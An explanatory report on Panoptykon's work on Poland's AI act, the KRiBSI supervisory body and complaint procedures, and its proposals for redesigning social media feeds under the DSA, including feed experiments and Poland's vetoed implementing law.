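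KRiBSI has seven voting members: a chair, two deputies and four people chosen by the regulators for competition and consumer protection, finance, broadcasting, and telecommunications. The digital ministry (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji) reduced the membership during drafting, according to its *Tabela uwag do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*. The data protection authority, the Ombudsman and the labour inspectorate have no vote, though the chair can invite their representatives to meetings. All four seats reserved for other institutions therefore go to economic regulators, although the consumer and broadcasting regulators also protect the public to some extent.

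The chair has fairly strong protection from political pressure. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent. It can dismiss the chair early only on grounds listed in the act, such as a criminal conviction or a conflict of interest. The chair picks the deputies from candidates who have passed an open competition.

KRiBSI's weakness is that it has no office of its own, though an earlier draft of the act provided for one. Staff of the digital ministry handle its administration and carry out its inspections. The act declares them independent when they work on KRiBSI's behalf, but they remain employees of a ministry that also funds AI research and development. KRiBSI also cannot inspect the secret services, whose use of AI is a natural concern for Panoptykon. The prime minister or the coordinator of the secret services supervises that use,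 though the Internal Security Agency must now include a separate section on AI in its activity report.

The ministry received conflicting demands in the consultations on the bill. The Federation of Polish Entrepreneurs wanted to restrict KRiBSI's access to company documents and abolish its power to interpret the law, according to comments published by PIIT (2025), an IT industry chamber. KRiBSI kept both powers. A trade union wanted employers to be required to tell workers the name of any AI system they use and how it works, since workers could otherwise struggle to file a complaint. The employers' organisation Pracodawcy RP asked for a right to have AI decisions explained, which Panoptykon had long wanted too. The ministry postponed work on both high-risk systems and explanations.

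The act sets up an advisory council of 9 to 15 members. An early draft let only organisations with AI development among their statutory aims nominate candidates. *Stanowisko ws. projektu Ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (November 2024), by the civil society organisations Centrum Cyfrowe and Fundacja Instrat, warned that this could exclude them and Panoptykon. The final act also lets organisations that work on human rights, new technologies or "technological justice" nominate candidates. The council's opinions don't bind KRiBSI, but the council can have KRiBSI open a proceeding against a company.

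### An example: software that screens CVs

Suppose a private company in Łódź uses software to rank job applicants in early 2028, when the duties for hiring systems apply. Recruiters read only the top fifty CVs. The provider says the software is not high-risk because it only prepares material for a human decision.

The provider is almost certainly wrong. Screening job applications is on the Act's list, and software that ranks people by their expected performance profiles them. But nobody has to check the claim before the software goes on sale, and it changes who learns what:

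| | If the provider accepts that the system is high-risk | If the provider exempts it |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Must manage risks, check data, document the system and register it | Must document its reasons and register the system |
| KRiBSI | Can find the system in the EU database | Can find the system and the claimed exemption there |
| Employer | Must arrange human oversight and tell applicants about the system | Is likely to assume that these duties don't apply |
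| Applicant | Learns of the system and can ask for an explanation | May receive only an ordinary rejection |

A journalist or an organisation like Panoptykon could find the provider's entry in the database, but the entry would not show which employers use the software, so it would not lead them to the company in Łódź. The applicant could ask the company for her data under the GDPR, but she would first have to suspect that software had ranked her.

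The provider can also ask KRiBSI in advance, for PLN 150 (about €35), for an opinion on how the law applies to its product. If KRiBSI doesn't answer within 30 days, or 60 in especially complicated cases, the provider's own view becomes the official opinion and binds KRiBSI in that case. KRiBSI can later correct a mistaken opinion, but the provider must not suffer for having relied on it. If KRiBSI is overworked and misses the deadline, a false claim to an exemption could therefore become the official opinion.

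If the applicant does find out, she can complain to KRiBSI online, or on paper if she can't file electronically. She can describe the product without naming it, as long as she also gives the facts and her reasons for thinking that someone has broken the law. Organisations such as Panoptykon have the same right to complain, which meets part of Konopczyński's demand.

If KRiBSI then finds signs of a breach, it opens a proceeding, which may last up to six months. It can warn the provider or the employer, order them to correct the breach and impose a fine. They can appeal to a court in Warsaw.

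The applicant has a much weaker position. The act sets no specific deadline for KRiBSI to examine her complaint. Only those under investigation are parties to the proceeding, so she has no right as a party to see the file or to appeal if KRiBSI clears them. Poland's Ombudsman had criticised an earlier draft on similar grounds in RPO (2025), arguing that it left complainants worse off than the ordinary procedure for complaints about public bodies.

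If KRiBSI decides that the employer broke the law, it must order the employer to undo the effects within 14 days. The act doesn't specify whether this could include reconsidering her application. KRiBSI can also accept the employer's offer to repair the damage as part of a settlement that reduces the fine, but it can't force the employer to settle. To claim compensation for discrimination, she would have to go to court herself. She could also take the matter to the labour inspectorate. If KRiBSI's chair has put the inspectorate on the list of rights bodies, KRiBSI has to open a proceeding when the inspectorate asks for one.

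## How does Panoptykon want social media feeds to be redesigned?

Panoptykon wants the largest platforms to stop ranking posts by how strongly people are likely to react, and to build feeds from what users say they want to see. Because lawmakers left recommender systems off the AI Act's high-risk list, the foundation relies on the DSA. It does not object to ranking itself. Civitates' *Grantee Spotlight*, a profile of the recommender task force that Civitates funds, says people would be "entirely lost" without algorithmic filters.

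### How engagement-based ranking works

A feed can show only a tiny part of what a platform holds, so the recommender system first selects a pool of candidate posts. For each one it predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, comment on it, share it or keep watching. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment) + …

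Other software may then remove harmful posts or vary the mix. The posts with the highest scores go to the top.

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 2 and an angry reaction 5. It has two posts for a user in Gdańsk, a photo of a new playground and a rumour that the city will close it:

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of an angry reaction | Score if anger counts 5 | Score if anger counts 0 |
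|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo | 20% | 2% | 1% | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Rumour | 5% | 5% | 8% | 0.55 | 0.15 |

At first, the rumour ranks well above the photo because anger contributes 0.40 of its 0.55 points. When the company sets the weight of anger to zero, the photo ranks first, even though the predictions about the user haven't changed.

Facebook made such a choice in 2018, when it began to give emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like. Documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed indicated that the new formula systematically rewarded divisive and misleading posts. European political parties complained that the formula forced them to publish more negative material, because posts about policy no longer reached people. Facebook later reversed the change, and users then saw less problematic content, according to *Fixing Recommender Systems* (2023),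 a briefing available from the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works.

The briefing also cites a 2016 internal Facebook presentation, according to which 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's recommendation tools. That figure counts everyone who joined through the tools, including some who would presumably have found the groups anyway, so it overstates how many joined because of the tools.

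### The Facebook case studies

Panoptykon has published two investigations of what Facebook shows to anxious people, each following a single user. It carried out both with Sapieżyński, a researcher at Northeastern University.

The first, "Algorithms of Trauma", appeared in October 2021 and concerned a Facebook user who kept getting disturbing ads that played on her worries. She switched off sensitive interests in her ad settings, but this didn't stop the ads. In an article published by EDRi (2021), Panoptykon explained that the setting only limits which groups advertisers can select. Facebook still profiles the user and decides who sees which ad.

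Better evidence for that distinction comes from a 2019 study of American job ads, which Sapieżyński co-wrote and *Fixing Recommender Systems* summarises. The researchers gave their ads the same target audience and bidding strategy, but Facebook delivered ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was up to 90% male, and ads for supermarket cashiers to one that was 85% female. The researchers hadn't asked for this, so the skew must have arisen in delivery.

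The sequel, from December 2023, dealt with ordinary posts. A woman whom Panoptykon calls Joanna repeatedly told Facebook that she did not want to see posts about accidents, murders and deaths. They kept coming, sometimes more than a dozen in a week about the same event. Panoptykon's *Algorytmy traumy 2* (2023) explains that clicking "I don't want to see this" is itself a form of engagement, which is what the algorithm looks for. In *Algorithms of Trauma 2. How Facebook Feeds on Your Fears*, Grodecka turned the case into a podcast episode.

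One user can show that a control failed on one occasion, but not how often it fails or whether she would have seen even more of these posts without using it. Panoptykon's explanation is also a hypothesis about software it could not inspect. Mozilla's research on YouTube found that buttons such as "Dislike" and "Don't recommend channel" did not effectively prevent unwanted recommendations, which makes the general complaint more credible.

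### The three briefings

The foundation's proposals are in three briefings that it wrote with the coalition People vs. Big Tech and a changing group of outside experts. The briefings are joint positions, though Szymielewicz and Głowacka drafted the first and Szymielewicz drafted the third.

*Fixing Recommender Systems* came out on 25 August 2023, the day the DSA's duties began to apply to the first very large platforms. Nobody had told these companies how to assess and reduce systemic risks under Articles 34 and 35. The briefing therefore lists six ways in which feeds may cause harm:

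- promoting posts that come close to breaking the platform's rules;
- giving more reach to users who provoke the strongest reactions;
- boosting some voices and suppressing others;
- exploiting personal vulnerabilities;
- encouraging compulsive use;
- delivering content and ads in discriminatory ways.

The evidence for the briefing's six items varies in strength. For the second, the briefing cites a study of American Facebook pages and groups in which the most active 1% of accounts produced 35% of all interactions. That finding comes from a huge sample, but the claim that such users are also the most abusive is based on 219 accounts. For the fourth, the briefing cites bots that the *Wall Street Journal* set up on TikTok. When a bot lingered over weight-loss and exercise videos, they soon made up more than half of its feed, though a bot can't show how such a feed affects a teenager. The briefing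 calls all six items hypotheses and says platforms hold the data needed to test them.

The briefing recommends that platforms disclose which signals they use and how much weight each has, what the "not interested" button changes, and how much of their most visible content they had themselves flagged as borderline. Platforms would also provide a chart of the whole system and describe each component's inputs, training data and objective. This is far more than the main parameters that Article 27 requires. The Commission can demand much fuller explanations, but the briefing recommends giving them to independent researchers and auditors too.

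The second briefing, People vs. Big Tech's *Prototyping User Empowerment*, proposes nine changes to platforms' interfaces to give users more control, including better ways to give feedback on posts, a choice of which signals shape the feed, and tools that protect wellbeing. Article 27 already requires platforms that offer several versions of a feed to let users switch between them easily, but it doesn't require platforms to create more versions or let people adjust individual signals. The briefing calls its designs a starting point that platforms should test with users.

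Controls help only those who use them, and the third briefing concentrates on what everyone else sees. People vs. Big Tech's *Safe by Default* proposes five changes to the standard settings:

| Proposed default | Closest duty in the DSA | What the briefing adds |
|---|---|---|
| No profiling based on behaviour | Offer one version of the feed without profiling (Article 38) | Users would have to opt in to behavioural profiling, instead of having to opt out |
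| Ranking by relevance and credibility | Assess and reduce systemic risks (Articles 34 and 35) | A specific goal for the ranking |
| Tools for deliberate choice | Explain the main parameters and let users switch (Article 27) | Sliders, a reset button and feeds run by outside companies |
| Obstacles to impulsive use | Reduce systemic risks (Article 35) | Prompts before sharing and limits on resharing |
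| No addictive features | No manipulative interfaces (Article 25); assess risks to wellbeing (Article 34) | An end to infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications that are on by default |

The coalition released the briefing on 7 March 2024, along with a letter to the Commission from more than a dozen organisations. They wanted the changes in place before that year's European elections, according to People vs. Big Tech's *Civil Society Groups Demand Social Media Platforms Go “Safe By Default”* (2024). The Panoptykon Foundation also contributed to a joint submission on the Commission's election guidelines for large platforms, which discussed how to slow the spread of viral posts that threaten a vote.

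*Safe by Default* proposes a standard feed based on interests that people declare and buttons such as "show me more". Joanna's clicks on those buttons would count as instructions. The feed would also favour "bridging" posts, which very different kinds of users rate positively. But if someone never declared an interest or pressed a button, most of their feed would depend on the platform's general idea of a good post.

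The weakest part of the proposal is its call for platforms to favour credible and legitimate sources, especially on sensitive topics. *Fixing Recommender Systems* criticises platforms for making editorial choices in secret and suppressing some voices. Publishing the criteria would reduce the conflict, but a company would still decide which news outlets deserve an audience. The DSA also uses the GDPR's broad definition of profiling, which may cover predictions based on declared interests, so a platform that adopted the briefing's default might still need a separate, plainer feed to comply with Article 38.

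### What experiments on feeds have found

The simplest feed without profiling shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first. Guess and colleagues (2023) tested it with Meta's cooperation around the 2020 American election in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* For three months, randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users who had agreed to take part got a chronological feed. They spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Panoptykon's view that engagement-based ranking keeps people scrolling. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms. Their political attitudes did not measurably change.

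The comparison may make Meta's usual algorithm look better than it is. Other researchers pointed out in 2024 that the company had emergency measures against misinformation in place around the election, so the ordinary feed probably contained less misinformation than usual. *Fixing Recommender Systems* had asked platforms to disclose when they used such measures and what happened.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, an American research centre, warns in *Better Feeds* (2025) that chronological feeds can reward spam, because whoever posts most often appears most often. It wants platforms to rank for long-term user value, meaning what people still consider worthwhile on reflection, and to test the results in experiments lasting many months. This is a good argument against treating a chronological feed as the safe alternative, but a weaker one against *Safe by Default*, which also proposes ranking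 by something better than clicks. The institute would give platforms more freedom to use behavioural data, provided that the feed serves the user's lasting interests.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) is the closest test of Panoptykon's main idea. It compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. The algorithm amplified angry posts and attacks on political opponents, and users did not prefer the political posts it chose for them. Ranking by stated preferences reduced the hostility but tended to favour posts from the user's own political side, so a feed ranked this way could become both more pleasant and more one-sided. Bridging signals are meant to counter this one-sidedness.

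*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. After ten days, those who saw fewer hostile partisan posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect is small, and nobody knows how long it lasts. The study also matters to Panoptykon because the researchers did it without X's help, which makes the briefing's request for feeds run by outside companies look technically realistic.

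Changing a feed's default settings may not undo the effects of the old ones. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on moved people's political opinions somewhat to the right, but turning it off did not move them back. The algorithm had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. The reset button Panoptykon proposes would need to deal with those accounts as well as the stored profile.

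Together, the experiments support Panoptykon's criticism of engagement-based ranking better than they support any particular replacement. *Safe by Default* itself asks platforms to test and refine its measures first, since changes to such complex systems could cause new harm.

### Enforcement of the DSA

The Commission has so far done more about transparency and addictive design than about the formula that ranks posts. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million for X in December 2025, concerned misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data. In July 2025, Panoptykon and other organisations had filed a complaint on a separate issue, accusing X of letting advertisers target people by sensitive characteristics such as political views and health, which Article 26 of the DSA forbids.

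The Commission moved closer to the position in *Safe by Default* in February 2026, when it reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. The briefing lists the first three among the features to abolish. TikTok can respond before any final decision, and the preliminary finding doesn't show that the briefing influenced the Commission.

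National courts can also enforce the rules on feeds. In October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to make it easy for Dutch users to choose a feed without profiling and to stop switching them back to the profiled one. Bits of Freedom, another EDRi member, brought the case. The ruling makes the option in Article 38 more useful but leaves the profiled feed as the default.

Two 2026 articles on the website of the DSA Observatory, a research project on the law, consider what else the EU could do. Both are titled *Reclaiming the Algorithm*. The first describes ranking for engagement as a weakness in Europe's defences against disinformation. It cites a survey in which 76% of young Europeans said they had seen false news in the past week, though people can see false news on any kind of feed. The second calls for interoperability, which would let people use one company's network with another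 company's feed. It argues that a choice of operators could protect consumers from manipulation under the planned Digital Fairness Act, an EU consumer law. Manipulative design is common well beyond the largest platforms, and the Act could cover services that the DSA's strictest rules do not.

### Poland's implementing law

Poland was more than two and a half years late in setting up its national system for enforcing the DSA, which was due by 17 February 2024. The delay was partly due to a government proposal in autumn 2024 that the head of UKE, the telecoms regulator, should review platforms' decisions to block or keep content, which the DSA did not require.

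Panoptykon opposed the first version as a threat to free speech. In January 2025, Panoptykon and the Helsinki Foundation (HFPC) asked the government to restrict the cases in which UKE could order a block and to let more people use a second procedure, for restoring posts that platforms had wrongly removed (Panoptykon and HFPC, 2025).

The final bill gave them much of this. It limited blocking to 27 serious offences, provided for judicial oversight and let people whose posts were disputed take part in the case. Members of parliament also widened the restoration procedure after Panoptykon lobbied them, as the foundation recounts in EDRi's *President’s veto further delays the implementation of the DSA in Poland* (2026). For a group like SIN, complaining to UKE could have been far quicker than suing Meta.

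Panoptykon now defended the bill. Shortly before the president's decision, it published an appeal by 132 experts to his wife, Marta Nawrocka, who had campaigned against online dangers, as Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes Orwellian law allowing blocking of online content* (2026) reports. She replied that she agreed users needed protection, but President Nawrocki vetoed the bill in January 2026 because he feared official interference. Szymielewicz called the veto political rather than substantive, according to the Warsaw Business Journal.

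The government then split the bill. Nawrocki signed the less controversial half in September. That half makes the head of UKE Poland's digital services coordinator and, as Interia Biznes' *Prezydent podpisał ustawę pozwalającą na wdrożenie DSA* (2026) reported, allows Poland to penalise platforms. It took effect on 6 November, according to InternetUA's *Президент Польщі ветував законопроєкт про цифрові послуги* (2026). A week later Nawrocki vetoed the other half, which contained the blocking powers and the restoration procedure.

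His reasons had changed somewhat. He accepted that the government had at first listened to him, but said the Senate had then widened officials' powers again. He also said that only judges should decide whether a post is a crime (WirtualneMedia.pl, *Prezydent zawetował ustawę o blokowaniu nielegalnych treści w internecie*, 2026). He objected, too, that officials could put a whole domain on a register of blocked sites because of one illegal comment (Petryszyn, *Prezydenckie weto i obawy o cenzurę*, 2026). If the text allowed that, it was a serious flaw, but parliament could fix it by limiting orders to individual posts. Panoptykon's defence of the January bill does not address this objection, because that defence was about an earlier version of the text.

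Ministers replied that the veto protected criminals. Notes from Poland's *Polish president vetoes law on removing harmful online content, warning of "censorship"* (2026) reports that the content covered by the bill included incitement to suicide and contracts for murder. Warsaw Business Journal's *President vetoes law blocking illegal content on the internet* (2026) also lists fraud, identity theft and human trafficking, and reports that users could have appealed.

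The vetoes have had less effect on feeds than some critics suggested, because the DSA's rules on feeds already applied to the largest platforms in Poland. After the first veto, a Commission spokesperson cited in Tech Policy Press' *Poland's DSA Veto Shows How National Politics Can Stall EU Tech Rules* named greater control over recommender systems among the things Polish citizens stood to lose. Poland did lack a national coordinator to whom researchers, for instance, could complain when a platform refused them data, as noted in the January letter published by ngo.pl. The law signed in September created that coordinator.

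The larger loss is the restoration procedure, which the DSA does not require and Panoptykon had spent about a year improving. It has now failed twice alongside blocking powers the foundation never asked for. After the first veto, Panoptykon said it would keep pressing for a way to challenge wrongful blocks without going to court. It also wanted more money and staff for the coordinator, public funding for out-of-court dispute bodies, and an advisory council that includes civil society.
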